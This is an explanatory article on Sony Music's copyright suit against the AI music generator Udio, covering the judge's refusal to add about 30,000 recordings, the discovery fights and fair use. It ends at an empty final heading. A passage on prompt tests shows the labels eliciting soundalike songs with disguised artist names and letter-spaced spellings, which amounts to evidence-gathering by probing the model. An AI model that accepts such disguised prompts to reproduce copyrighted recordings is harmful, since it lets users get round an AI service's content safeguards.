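# Sony Music v. Udio: the ruling that refused to add 30,000 recordings

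## The parties, the lawsuit and how such a case proceeds

On June 29, 2026, Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to let the record company Sony Music expand its copyright lawsuit against Udio, which sells an AI music generator. Sony wanted to increase the number of recordings in the suit from 333 to 30,442. Hellerstein objected that adding that many recordings so late in the exchange of evidence would delay the case. He did not decide whether Udio may train its models on the recordings. Press coverage began on June 30 with MLex's *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026) and continued into July. Later that month, Sony Music's *Complaint* (2026) began a separate lawsuit over the other recordings.

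### Udio and the record companies

Udio is the trading name of Uncharted Labs, Inc., which has its offices in Manhattan. A team of former researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched the service on April 10, 2024. A user types a description of a song, which can include a genre, theme or lyrics, and within seconds receives two audio files to keep or rework. Paying subscribers can also upload a recording as a starting point. The service was free at first, with a limit of 600 files a month. In May 2024, according to UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025), Udio introduced subscriptions from $10 a month for 1,200 thirty-second clips to $30 for 4,800. David Ding, a co-founder and the chief executive at the time, said the aim was music that "sounds indistinguishable from music that's created by professional human producers".

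Udio's service runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training means running many examples through the program and adjusting those numbers until its output follows the patterns in the examples. Udio's examples, or training data, were audio files of existing music. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) describes the finished model as a store of information about musical styles that keeps no copies of recordings and does not stitch samples together. The record companies sued over the copying that takes place before the model is finished. They say Udio downloads recordings in bulk, cleans the files, converts them into a format the model can use and only then trains on them.

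The plaintiffs did not sue over the songs Udio generates, though they complained at length that those songs compete with their own. US law gives the owner of a sound recording no right to stop others from making a new recording that merely imitates it. Udio's lawyers relied on that rule in their answer to the complaint, and pointed out that it also allowed Taylor Swift to re-record albums whose original recordings belonged to someone else.

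The plaintiffs were companies belonging to Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group, the three "majors" of the record business. Udio estimated that together they control well over 75% of the recordings Americans tend to listen to. The plaintiffs own copyrights in sound recordings, meaning particular recorded performances. The underlying song, with its melody and words, has a separate copyright, which a music publisher usually owns or administers. Udio could therefore reach terms with the publishers and still face a record company in court, which was roughly its situation by the summer of 2026.

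### The complaint and the answer

On June 24, 2024, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the majors' trade body, announced that the majors had sued Udio in the Southern District of New York, the federal court that covers Manhattan, and Suno, a rival music generator, in Massachusetts. In *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024), the RIAA accused both companies of copying recordings on a massive scale and hiding how much they had taken. The New York case is the original action, in which Hellerstein ruled two years later.

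A civil case in a US federal court starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts, names the laws the defendant allegedly broke and asks for a remedy. In their complaint, UMG Recordings (2024) and the other labels made two claims of copyright infringement, one for recordings made on or after February 15, 1972, which ordinary federal copyright protects, and one for older recordings, which a separate statute, the Music Modernization Act, protects. The labels asked for a declaration that Udio had infringed, an order for it to stop, damages and a jury trial.

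A plaintiff suing for copyright infringement must name the works it says were copied, which are called the asserted works. For each one, the plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original material from the work. It can win damages in that case only for works it has named. The labels listed theirs in an exhibit to the complaint. They acknowledged that the list was a sample, since they had no access to Udio's training data in June 2024. They had inferred the copying by writing prompts that hinted at famous recordings and listening to the results. One prompt that hinted at the Temptations produced a file whose melody and chords closely followed "My Girl".

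The defendant then files an answer, admitting or denying the allegations and raising its defences, or asks the judge to dismiss a claim by arguing that the alleged facts would not break the law even if they were true. Udio answered on August 1, 2024. Its lawyers wrote that the training recordings "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs in this case", and that the case was not a "whodunnit". They objected to the prompt tests, noting that hundreds of recordings of "My Way" exist, so an output that resembles the song does not prove that Frank Sinatra's version was in the data. But their main defence was that the copying was lawful as fair use.

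Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Congress gave criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples, and set out four factors for courts to consider. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts ask whether the copier is doing something new with the work or producing a substitute for it. The second is the nature of the work, with creative works such as music getting more protection than factual ones. The third is how much of the work the defendant took, and the fourth is how the use affects the work's market or value. No formula combines the factors, so judges weigh them together on the evidence. Udio argues that copying is fair when it happens inside a technical process, nobody hears the copies, and the process leads to new music. The labels reply that the new music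 competes with the recordings Udio copied to make it.

### Discovery and the amended complaint

Discovery follows the answer. In this stage, each side must give documents, data and testimony to the other. Udio sent its first requests for documents on September 16, 2024, and the two sides were still exchanging documents when Hellerstein ruled in June 2026.

Udio agreed to let the labels inspect its training data and source code. It wanted proof that the labels owned the recordings they were suing over, and the two sides put the resulting dispute before Hellerstein on March 4, 2025, in a joint letter, *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al. v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* (2025). By then the labels had agreed to hand over copyright registrations and some of the documents showing how rights had passed between owners. They refused to produce deposit copies for every work, which are the versions an owner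 files with the US Copyright Office when registering a recording. They also refused to produce the contracts behind recordings registered as works made for hire, where the employer or commissioning company counts as the author.

Udio argued that it needed the deposit copies because one song can exist in several similar recordings with different owners. For example, one company owns the original recording of Swift's "Love Story" and Swift owns the later one. Without the registered version, Udio said, it could not check whether a file in its data was the labels' recording. The labels called this a distraction, arguing that Udio had already admitted training on their music and now wanted a string of "mini trials" over ownership. Hellerstein ordered the labels to produce the deposit copies. They asked him to reconsider, and Udio responded in late April with its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition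 to Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025).

The quarrel partly explains why the number of asserted works matters so much to both sides. Each recording on the list can come with its own registration, deposit copy and contracts. Udio had already stated in the March letter that if the labels asserted more works, it would be entitled to ownership information for those too.

A plaintiff can change its complaint as a case goes on, but may need the court's permission, called leave to amend. Under the schedule in the original action, the labels could amend without leave until March 25, 2025. They asked for more time, and Hellerstein refused, but he told them they could seek leave whenever it was convenient, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Extend Time For Amended Complaint In AI Music Copyright Suit* (2025).

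The labels filed an amended complaint on October 6, 2025, keeping the two infringement claims and adding a circumvention claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They alleged that Udio got its recordings by "stream ripping" them from YouTube, using software to defeat the encryption meant to stop people from downloading what they can stream. Udio asked Hellerstein to dismiss the circumvention claim, but he refused on April 15, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported.

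### The settlements and the 333 recordings

By the time of that ruling, Sony was suing alone. Universal had settled with Udio in October 2025, the same month as the amended complaint, and agreed to license its music for a new AI service that Udio planned to open in 2026. Warner settled in November and also signed a licence. A settlement ends the claims between the parties without a ruling on who was right, so neither deal produced a decision on fair use.

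Udio reached further licensing agreements in 2026, with Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent music companies, in January and with the publisher Kobalt in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. In June the National Music Publishers' Association announced an industry-wide deal. Its president, David Israelite, said Udio had "accepted that it needs permission from publishers and labels". The planned service was by then called Starstruck, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music moves to add more than 30,000 copyrighted recordings*, which covers the case up to May.

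Sony continued the lawsuit, with three of its companies left as plaintiffs in the original action: Sony Music Entertainment, Arista Music and Arista Records. Rob Stringer, the chairman of Sony Music Group, had said the previous year that AI companies should license music directly from its owners before they launch a product, which Udio had not done.

The settlements also explain the number 333. Todd (2026), in *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs*, wrote that Sony wanted to add works to "the initial 333 in the case", while Music Business Worldwide wrote of the 333 works that "remain". The court papers support the second description. In the joint letter of March 2025, the labels put the number of recordings in the June 2024 complaint, then still in force, at 1,670. The labels sorted that list by owner, into Universal Works, Sony Works and Warner Works, so it was easy to divide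 when two of the three owners left.

If the list did not otherwise change, Universal and Warner took 1,337 recordings out of the case with them, and Sony's 333 were about a fifth of the original total. On that assumption, "initial" would be correct for Sony's own share but misleading about the lawsuit, which began with about five times as many recordings and shrank because two plaintiffs made deals. Nobody had chosen 333 as a fair measure of what Udio copied. Sony Music's *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026), the draft in which Sony tried to replace the list, is a marked-up copy of the previous complaint and shows how the plaintiffs changed. Sony's lawyers struck out the Universal and Warner companies and added several more Sony labels, including LaFace, Ultra and Zomba.

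### Summary judgment and trial

Sony Music filed that draft on May 22, 2026, with its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026). At the time, two stages remained, and the exchange of documents was due to close on June 26. The court later moved that date to August 25.

In a motion for summary judgment, one side asks the judge to decide a claim or defence without a trial, arguing that no fact that matters is in dispute. Sony and Udio were both expected to file such motions on fair use. The question suits summary judgment fairly well here because Udio has admitted so much about how it built its models. But the two sides still disagree about some of the facts behind the four fair use factors, especially how Udio's output affects the market for recorded music. A judge who finds a real dispute over such a fact has to leave it for trial.

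Most civil cases settle before trial, and two of the three major plaintiffs in this one have already settled. If Sony and Udio do go to trial, the jury would hear any issues the judge had not resolved. Those could include whether Sony owns a particular recording on the list, whether Udio infringed willfully, and how much it should pay.

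## How Sony identified its recordings in Udio's training data

Only Udio knew which recordings it had copied, because the copies were on its own computers. An owner suing over pirated CDs can easily identify the copied works by buying a disc, but Sony could identify recordings beyond the sample in its first complaint only after its lawyers and experts had examined Udio's files.

### Evidence available before the lawsuit

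Before suing, the labels wrote to Udio and accused it of training on their recordings. In its draft second amended complaint, Sony Music says Udio did not deny this or claim to have used other, legally acquired music. Udio replied that its training data was "competitively sensitive" and a trade secret, and that large-scale copying of recordings was fair use. It also told the labels that their concerns rested on "a highly speculative assumption" about the data. The labels later quoted that phrase in the joint letter of March 2025, *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al. v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*.

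The reply gave the labels good reason to be suspicious, but it did not identify any recordings. Sony treats it as a confession, arguing that nobody needs a fair use defence without having copied something. That reads too much into the reply, because lawyers often argue that their client did not do something and that it would have been lawful anyway.

To identify their recordings in Udio's training data, the labels relied on prompt tests. The prompts described a famous recording by its decade, subject, genre and performer, and the labels supplied lyrics from the song so that any similarity in melody or rhythm would be easier to hear. Udio's service generated 12 files containing parts of Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". The prompt for one file spelled Carey's name with a space between each letter. Sony said the melody and chords of that file were virtually identical to the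 original on every line but one. A prompt about "a 1983 song by an American singer and dancer", with lyrics from "Billie Jean", produced a tune close to part of Michael Jackson's recording. Another prompt, for a song by an artist whose name "rhymes with Truce Stringbean", produced vocals that sounded like Bruce Springsteen.

Users had already found a similar method. On April 17, 2024, a week after Udio launched, one user copied the description of an album by the rapper Bladee from the website RateYourMusic into Udio and got a song in what sounded like Bladee's voice. Within three hours, Udio had removed several such files. It also temporarily switched off the mode that let users send prompts to the model unaltered. When Carey soundalikes attracted attention, Udio said their creator had exploited a bug that the company had since fixed.

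Sony argues that Udio could not have produced such close resemblances without training on the recordings. This is too strong for melodies, since Udio could have trained on a cover version instead. An imitation of the singer's voice is better evidence, because a cover by someone else would not contain it, but it may not show which of the singer's recordings Udio used. Sony also had to test each song separately, and a failed prompt did not show that a recording was absent. Sony says only that the method "sometimes" revealed recordings in the data. The results were enough to support a lawsuit, but the method could not have produced a list of 30,000 recordings.

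### The dispute over access and proof

The labels and Udio disagreed about how to identify the recordings in the training data. In January 2025 Udio's lawyers suggested relying on metadata, the information attached to an audio file, such as its title and artist. The labels refused because metadata could be incomplete or wrong, and they said whoever added it might have had a reason to mislabel the file. They also assumed that Udio would never accept metadata alone as proof that it had copied a recording. They wanted to use Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings by their sound. The dispute went to a special master, an official who handles part of a case for the judge.

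The labels had proposed that Udio look up their recordings by International Standard Recording Code, a number that identifies a particular recording, so that the labels would not have to produce deposit copies. By March, Udio was objecting that the labels had just called metadata unreliable. The labels replied that an owner must apply for one of these codes, which then stays with the recording permanently, whereas they did not know where the metadata in Udio's files came from.

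Udio also called Audible Magic a "black box" because it could not see which recordings the labels had supplied to the company. The labels replied that they had sent Audible Magic the same recordings they released to the public and deposited with the Copyright Office, so any file in Udio's data that matched one of them had to be a copy of the registered recording.

Udio challenged the first step in that chain. The labels had offered declarations about their usual practice, but the signers had not deposited the recordings themselves and could not say from their own knowledge what each deposit contained. Udio's *Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion* (2025) also cited an acknowledgement that Universal might not have deposit copies of some older recordings. The objection was reasonable, because a label with a consistent practice could still have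 registered a different version of a song decades ago.

The labels had a stronger answer on the matching itself. They cited *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications*, a piracy case against an internet provider, in which a federal appeals court held that a jury could rely on Audible Magic's records without comparing the songs itself. An expert in that case put the technology's error rate at about one in three billion, and the defendant offered no contrary evidence. Udio responded that *Grande* concerned what evidence is enough to win at trial, while this dispute was about which documents a defendant may see beforehand, and that nobody had yet given Hellerstein evidence that Audible Magic was reliable. But by the end of April 2025, Udio had partnered with Audible Magic to fingerprint the songs its users generate, which makes it harder for Udio to argue that the technology does not work.

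On April 8, 2025, Hellerstein ordered the labels to produce the deposit copies, finding that their alternatives were "not the best evidence of ownership". The order also covered their contracts with artists, according to *Judge Hellerstein orders record labels to produce deposit copies of registered works* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The labels had offered contracts for only a tenth of the recordings.

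On May 1, Judge Hellerstein clarified that the labels could hand over copies of the deposit copies, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Judge Hellerstein clarifies UMG Recordings plaintiffs can produce copies of deposit copies* (2025). According to the blog, this was probably a relief to Universal, which had said that finding a single original could mean searching by hand through tens of thousands of uncatalogued boxes.

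All this was over the original list, which covered fewer than 100 artists. The labels had already warned that the list would grow much longer once they saw the training data, and that they would then want to renegotiate how much proof of ownership they had to produce.

### Inspection and fingerprinting

The inspection took place in secured rooms at the office of Udio's outside lawyers. Udio (2026) told the court in a brief that the labels' side had to use designated computers with no internet access and, with limited exceptions, could not take copies of the data out of the room. Udio classed all the training data as "attorneys' eyes only", the most restrictive confidentiality level. The labels had not yet inspected the data in March 2025, and how promptly Sony worked after that became part of the later argument over amending the complaint.

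There were too many files to identify by listening, so Sony used audio fingerprinting. Software calculates a compact digital signature from the sound alone, so a missing or false title makes no difference. Audible Magic keeps a database of signatures from recordings that copyright owners have supplied. Sony sends Audible Magic recordings as a normal part of its business, and says the database included every recording on its proposed list.

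Sony's team made fingerprints of the files in Udio's training data and sent them to Audible Magic, which checked them against the database. When two fingerprints matched, Sony could link the file to a specific recording in its catalogue.

Sony says the process found "hundreds of thousands" of matches. Its draft complaint applies that phrase to audio files in one place and to copyrighted recordings in another. The two counts could differ, because YouTube, where Udio got much of its data, can hold many uploads of one recording. The complaint in the second action also counts recordings. If that count is right, Udio had copied a substantial part of Sony's catalogue, which the same complaint puts at "well over a million" recordings.

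Sony then chose about 30,000 recordings from the results to sue over. It said it had grounds to assert every match but wanted to keep the case manageable. According to the draft complaint, Sony was commercially exploiting all the recordings it chose. The newer ones had copyright registrations, and Sony had filed ownership schedules with the Copyright Office for those from before the 1972 cut-off. Sony did not say how it chose among recordings that met those conditions, so the list can't be treated as a random sample of what Udio copied.

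### What a match proves

A match is strong evidence that Udio had a copy of the recording in its dataset. Udio (2026) admitted in its April 2026 answer that it took audio from YouTube to use as training data, but neither that answer nor its first one identified the recordings.

Sony still has to prove that it owns each recording. If a recording was registered within five years of its release, the court will presume that the ownership details on the certificate are correct unless Udio shows otherwise. Udio wanted the artists' contracts so that it could challenge those details. It argues that if a label registered a recording as a work made for hire but the recording didn't legally qualify, the copyright belongs to the artist and the label cannot sue over it. The labels reply that their contracts usually also transfer the rights outright, so they would own the recording either way.

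A match also does not prove that Udio used the file to train a particular model. Sony itself says that Udio downloaded a vast collection, used "a portion" of it as training material, and removed unwanted material before training. Some matched files may therefore never have been used for training. This gap does not defeat the infringement claims, since Sony argues that Udio infringed as soon as it copied the recordings. It could matter for fair use, though, because Udio defends the copying based on what it did with the copies, and that defense would be harder to make for a file it never used.

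If Udio wins on fair use, it will owe nothing for the copying itself, however accurate the matches are.

### The fight over the size of the dataset

During the inspection, Sony's experts worked out the total number of audio files in Udio's training data. Sony blacked out that figure in the public version of its draft complaint, which it filed on May 22, 2026, because Udio considered it confidential. On June 1, Udio asked Hellerstein to keep the figure sealed. It did not ask him to hide which recordings Sony had found, and it did not concede that Sony's total was correct.

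In *Declaration of Andrew Sanchez* (2026), Udio's chief executive said competitors could compare the number with their own datasets and learn how much audio it takes to build a product like Udio's, saving themselves research costs. Hellerstein granted the request to seal the number. On June 3 he vacated that order and told the parties to brief the question "in the ordinary course", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data* (2026). He did not decide whether the public could see the number.

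Sony argued for disclosure on June 8 in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026). It cited the public's strong right to read complaints and said the scale of the copying was relevant to fair use. It also argued that rivals would learn nothing from a bare total about how Udio built its models. Hellerstein had sealed material about the training data before, but Sony said those passages described Udio's methods, while the total was "a lone aggregate number".

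Sony has the stronger argument. A competitor could benefit from knowing roughly how much data a rival needed, but Udio did not explain how anyone could learn much from a file count without also knowing which files it kept and how it processed them. Keeping the total secret also prevents anyone outside the case from working out what share of Udio's data came from Sony.

Udio's request also covered the number of Sony recordings found in the data, but Udio told Sony it had included this by mistake and would withdraw that part.

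No later ruling on the dataset's size has surfaced. Sony Music's July complaint described the inspection, again giving the number of matches as "hundreds of thousands" and leaving out the total. In a footnote, Sony Music said that everything the complaint cited from discovery in the original action was already on the public docket.

### Reconciling the counts

Sony's filings give three different figures for the recordings it wanted to sue over. Sony Music wrote in its motion of May 22, 2026 that the proposed complaint "asserts 30,442 copyrighted works", but the draft complaint attached to that motion listed "approximately 30,304 works". The second action, filed in July, covers 30,117.

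The motion is unclear about whether 30,442 was the new total or an addition to the existing 333. Sony first says that the complaint asserts 30,442 works, which sounds like a total, and then refers to "these additional works". Music Business Worldwide reported that Sony wanted to add 30,442. MLex wrote that Sony had asked to add 30,442 works, "up from 333", which combines the two readings.

The 30,442 recordings probably included the original 333. An amended complaint replaces the one before it, so Sony would have had to list the 333 again to keep suing over them. Subtracting them leaves 30,109 new recordings, only eight fewer than the 30,117 in the second action, which Sony says it brought over "the other works Udio infringed". If all 30,442 had been additions, Sony would have dropped at least 325 of them between May and July.

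That is possible, so the subtraction is not conclusive. Sony seems to have revised its list in any case, since two companies named as plaintiffs in the draft, Interscope Records and Zomba Recording Corporation, are missing from the second action. Even on the more likely reading, the second action must include at least eight recordings that were not on the May list.

The figure of 30,304 is harder to explain. If it were the total, only 29,971 recordings would have been new, yet Hellerstein wrote of adding "more than 30,000 works". The figure may come from an earlier version of the list. The size of the proposed case differs by only about one per cent between the two readings of 30,442.

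## Sony's request to add the recordings and why the judge refused

Sony asked to add its list of recordings in May 2026, fourteen months after the period for changing the complaint freely had ended, so it needed the court's permission to amend. Two federal rules govern such requests, and a plaintiff can satisfy one and still fail the other.

### The rules on changing a complaint

Under Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the general rule on amendments, a plaintiff who can no longer amend at will needs either the other side's written consent or the judge's permission. Rule 15(a)(2) says the judge should give permission freely "when justice so requires". This wording favours the party seeking to amend. Plaintiffs often learn important facts only in discovery, and federal courts prefer to decide disputes on those facts rather than on what a lawyer could guess when filing.

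In *Foman v. Davis* (1962), the Supreme Court explained when a judge may refuse a request to amend a complaint. The plaintiff said her father had promised that if she cared for her mother, he would not make a will, so she would inherit a share of his estate. The trial judge dismissed her claim because the promise was only spoken. She asked to amend her complaint to claim the value of the care instead, and the judge refused without giving a reason.

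The Supreme Court reversed, and listed reasons that would have justified refusing the amendment: undue delay, bad faith or a wish to stall, repeated failure to fix the complaint through earlier amendments, undue prejudice to the other side, and futility, meaning that the new claim would fail anyway. Judges still use this list. A federal court in New York used it in *Order Granting 54 Motion for Leave to File an Amended Complaint* (2024), when it let a plaintiff amend a complaint after a dismissal.

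Appeals courts disagree about how much delay matters on its own. In Massachusetts, where the labels are suing Suno, undue delay alone can defeat an amendment, as Suno's lawyers pointed out in their *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026). Hellerstein must follow the Second Circuit, which is more forgiving. It held in *State Teachers Retirement Board v. Fluor* (1981) that mere delay, without bad faith or undue prejudice, does not justify refusing leave. Under *Block v. First Blood Associates* (1993), judges assess prejudice by asking, among other things, whether the change would force the other side to spend significantly more on discovery and trial preparation, or would significantly delay the end of the dispute. Udio therefore had to show that the late addition would hurt it.

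Under Rule 16(b)(4), a party can change the schedule that a judge sets for a case only "for good cause and with the judge's consent". When a plaintiff wants to amend after a deadline in the schedule, good cause depends mainly on diligence, meaning whether the plaintiff could have met the deadline with reasonable effort. A careless plaintiff can lose even if the amendment would do the defendant little harm.

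Which rule applies depends on how the judge worded the schedule. In *Sacerdote v. New York University* (2021), the Second Circuit reserved the stricter test for schedules that set a date after which no amendment will be permitted. If the date only ends the period for amending without permission, Rule 15 still applies. The schedule in the original action is of the second kind. Sony Music quoted it in the motion as allowing amended pleadings "without leave of the Court until March 25, 2025", which did not forbid later amendments made with the court's permission.

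Hellerstein's decision in April 2025 supports the reading that March 25 was not the final deadline for all changes. He refused to extend the period in which the labels could amend without leave, but told them that they could seek leave whenever it was convenient, as Mealey's reported. The labels did amend after March 25, when they added the circumvention claim. But he had not promised to grant leave, and a long enough extension would have let them add recordings without it.

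### Sony's arguments and the objections to them

Sony filed its motion under Rule 15(a)(2) on May 22, 2026, five weeks before the exchange of documents was due to end. It argued that it had been diligent, its claims were viable, Udio would suffer no prejudice, and a single case would be more efficient. Udio opposed the motion in early June, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs opposes Sony Music's motion to file Second Amended Complaint* (2026).

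Udio's lawyers, a Latham & Watkins team led by Andrew Gass and Britt Lovejoy, were also opposing a similar request on behalf of Suno. On May 21, Universal and Sony had asked to expand their Massachusetts suit against Suno from 560 recordings to 61,026. In its June 4 brief for Suno, Latham argued in detail against such late additions. Part of the brief concerns delays in inspecting Suno's data, which aren't evidence of what happened at Udio. The arguments about proof, cost and delay would apply to either company.

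Sony told Hellerstein that it had been diligent because it identified the additional recordings once it could see Udio's training data. In its draft complaint, Sony also noted that both earlier complaints had announced a plan to amend "at an appropriate time" with a longer list. The labels had given the same notice in a March 2025 joint letter with Udio (UMG Recordings and Udio, 2025).

Suno's lawyers argued that the warning counted against the labels, because a plaintiff that has known for two years that it will need a longer list has less excuse for being slow to produce one. According to their chronology, the labels said in January 2025 that they wanted to use Audible Magic on Suno's data but did not propose a method until May 16. The labels twice took most of a month to answer a proposal. The matching ran from November 3, 2025 to January 2, 2026. The labels had the results on January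 15 and waited another four months before asking to amend.

The labels said they had spent those four months confirming that they owned the matched recordings. Suno questioned what there was to check, since the labels had said earlier, when resisting requests for ownership documents, that they "systematically ensure" that the recordings they send to Audible Magic are the ones they deposited with the Copyright Office. This is a good point, but sending Audible Magic the right version of a song does not establish who owns the recording today or whether its registration is in order. Four months also does not seem long for checking some 60,000 recordings.

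The timetable at Udio is less clear. The labels had not inspected the training data by March 4, 2025, but the docket numbers show that the court entered a protocol setting the agreed terms for inspection between then and April 8. Sony filed its motion more than thirteen months later. The same expert, Daniel Delorey, supported the requests in both cases, and the labels filed them a day apart, so they may have prepared the two together. That would have been sensible for the labels, but it would do little to justify any delay in Udio's case while they worked on Suno's.

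In Massachusetts, the labels cited two decisions from Hellerstein's own court. In *Bridgeport Music v. Universal Music Group* (2008), the plaintiff asked to amend three weeks after a witness confirmed the fact it needed. In *Palmer/Kane v. Scholastic* (2015), the judge allowed an amendment because the plaintiff had searched diligently for unauthorised uses of photographs. Sony's position resembles *Palmer/Kane* more than *Bridgeport*, because Sony had to search for the copying before it could list what Udio had copied, and no single piece of testimony could have identified all the recordings.

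Sony said there was "no question" that it had a viable claim for direct infringement, which addressed futility, one of the *Foman* grounds for refusing an amendment. It had little to prove on this point because the new recordings raised the same kind of claim as the 333 already in the case, and Udio had answered that claim without asking Hellerstein to dismiss it. Latham did not argue futility in Massachusetts either. It objected that each recording needs its own proof of ownership and copying, the two elements of infringement the Supreme Court set out in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991).

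Hellerstein had already taken a strict view of that burden in April 2025, when he ordered the labels to produce deposit copies and wrote that each copyright "must be proven on its own". Suno quoted that line to the Massachusetts court. Sony could easily show that it had some 30,000 plausible claims, but under Hellerstein's approach it would also have to prove each one.

Sony also told the court that adding the recordings would not prejudice Udio and would "at most" require a later deadline for producing documents. Its proposed list was about 91 times as long as the existing one and 18 times as long as the original list of 1,670, which had already kept the two sides arguing about ownership for months. During that dispute, in 2025, the labels had called producing deposit copies for the 1,670 recordings an "immense burden", which made it hard for them to argue in 2026 that 30,000 would only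 move a deadline.

The comparison is a little unfair to Sony, because Universal was the company with the uncatalogued boxes. The number of contracts would also grow more slowly than the number of recordings. Udio had pointed out in its March letter that one contract can cover many recordings, and that the original 1,670 involved fewer than 100 artists. At the same ratio, 30,442 recordings would involve about 1,800 artists, though the number could be higher if Sony's longer list included many artists with only a few recordings each. Either way, Sony would have had to find many contracts, some of them decades old, and Udio would have had to read them.

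Udio had also argued that listing many recordings does not relax a plaintiff's duty to prove it owns them. It cited *In re Napster* (2002), in which record companies had asserted 213 works and both they and the judge expected the number to reach the thousands. The judge still ordered them to produce all their ownership documents for recordings registered as works made for hire. Sony could read the case differently, because that judge dealt with the prospect of thousands of works by supervising the ownership evidence.

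Suno raised another burden, which Sony's motion did not address. The labels argue that AI-generated songs take business away from real recordings, which makes royalty and listening figures relevant for each recording they sue over. For the 560 recordings in Massachusetts, the labels had agreed to produce figures from eleven streaming services and social media platforms. Suno said it would need the same for the other 60,000. These figures are usually stored in databases, so extracting them for more recordings should be much easier than finding old contracts, but experts for both sides would still have to analyse them.

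Sony would have had to produce most of the extra material, and it was offering to do so. Udio would have had to review the material and wait. The delay could hurt Udio, even though delay helps some defendants, because its main defence is that its copying was lawful and an earlier ruling in its favour would free it from the claim sooner. Suno made the same complaint, saying that a company with a good fair use defence should not have to wait while the plaintiff rebuilds its case.

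Sony argued that adding the new recordings would be efficient because they rested on "the same underlying facts already alleged". It said one judge could deal with all of them, and nobody would have to explain twice how Udio built its models. Latham, arguing for Suno, responded that tens of thousands of extra works would complicate a case that was already two years old. It said the labels should instead file a new suit, which the court could treat as related to the first.

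How much work a single case would save depends on what Sony would do if it lost the motion. Sony was unlikely to drop the other recordings, and three weeks after the ruling it sued over them separately. Refusing leave to add them made the original case simpler, but the courts would still have to decide who owns the 30,000 recordings if Udio's fair use defence fails.

### The proposal to postpone the ownership evidence

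As an alternative, Sony proposed that Hellerstein add the recordings but postpone discovery about who owned them until after both sides had filed their summary judgment motions on fair use. The two sides would then need the ownership contracts only if Udio lost on fair use.

The labels proposed the same thing in Massachusetts, and Suno objected on two grounds. It said that a ruling on fair use before proof of ownership would amount to an advisory opinion, in which a court answers a hypothetical question. The judge in that case had already refused, in October 2024, to let the labels litigate fair use before ownership. Suno also cited the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the copyrighted work. It argued that evidence that AI songs harm the sales of 560 recordings does not show that they harm the sales of 60,000 others. If the labels asked for a ruling on all of the recordings,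 Suno would ask the judge to postpone the ruling until Suno had the evidence to respond.

The advisory-opinion argument would also rule out something courts often do, which is to assume one disputed point in order to decide another that will end the case. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected Oracle's computer code, then decided that Google's use of it was fair. A judge could likewise assume that Sony owns its recordings, and if the judge then rejected the fair use defense, Sony would still have to prove ownership.

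The argument about market harm is better, and Sony's offer did not fully address it. Sony proposed to postpone only "ownership-related discovery". Royalty and listening figures are evidence about the market, so Udio could still have demanded them for all 30,000 recordings before the fair use motions. Sony might have prevented this by agreeing to argue market harm on the original 333 recordings alone, or on a sample, but its motion contained no such commitment.

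### The order of June 29

Hellerstein denied the motion in docket entry 183. He wrote that adding the recordings "near the close of document discovery" would require "substantial additional production and review", lead to more disputes and change the scope of the case, as Music Business Worldwide reported. He added, in a passage Todd quotes, that the expansion would prejudice Udio by delaying "the legal questions at the heart of this matter" and would "considerably prolong the proceedings".

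The judge had good reason to predict more disputes. The argument over deposit copies and contracts had required a joint letter, a ruling, a request for reconsideration and a clarification, for a list about a twentieth as long. Both sides had already made clear that a longer list would restart it.

The legal questions the judge had in mind must include fair use, on which both sides expected to seek summary judgment. He may also have been thinking of the circumvention claim, which he had declined to dismiss in April, while noting that he needed "a greater factual record" to decide whether YouTube's protections are the kind the statute covers. Adding recordings that Udio collected in the same way would do little to clarify either question.

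In the reported passages, the judge does not name the test he applied, but his reasons fit Rule 15 much better than Rule 16. He cited more production and review, and a later answer to the main questions, which are the two kinds of harm the Second Circuit described in *Block*. Under Rule 16, he would have begun with whether Sony had been diligent, and the quoted reasons include no finding on that. He most likely refused leave because of undue prejudice, made worse by the lateness of the request.

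Hellerstein objected to the timing of Sony's request, but in the quoted parts of his order he neither accuses Sony of needless delay nor accepts the labels' explanation. Complete Music Update's *Judge should block major label attempts to expand track lists* (2026) reports that he ruled against Sony despite the labels' argument that their first lists came from "a highly manual and burdensome process" because the AI companies would not disclose their training data.

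His reasons also do not fully explain why he rejected Sony's alternative, which was to postpone discovery about ownership until after the fair use motions. That would have postponed most of the extra production and most of the likely disputes. Adding the recordings would still have changed the scope of the case, and the market evidence might still have caused delay. Hellerstein does not address the proposal directly in the quoted passages. He may have had those problems in mind, or he may have doubted that Udio would wait long to contest ownership once the recordings were in the case.

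The order settled only the scope of the original action, which Hellerstein called "the case before me". He did not rule on whether Udio had copied the excluded recordings or whether Sony owned them, and he did not rule on fair use for those recordings or for the 333. On July 20 Sony put its claims over the excluded recordings into the second action, which raises the separate question of whether a plaintiff may divide its claims that way.

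### Whether the refusal was justified

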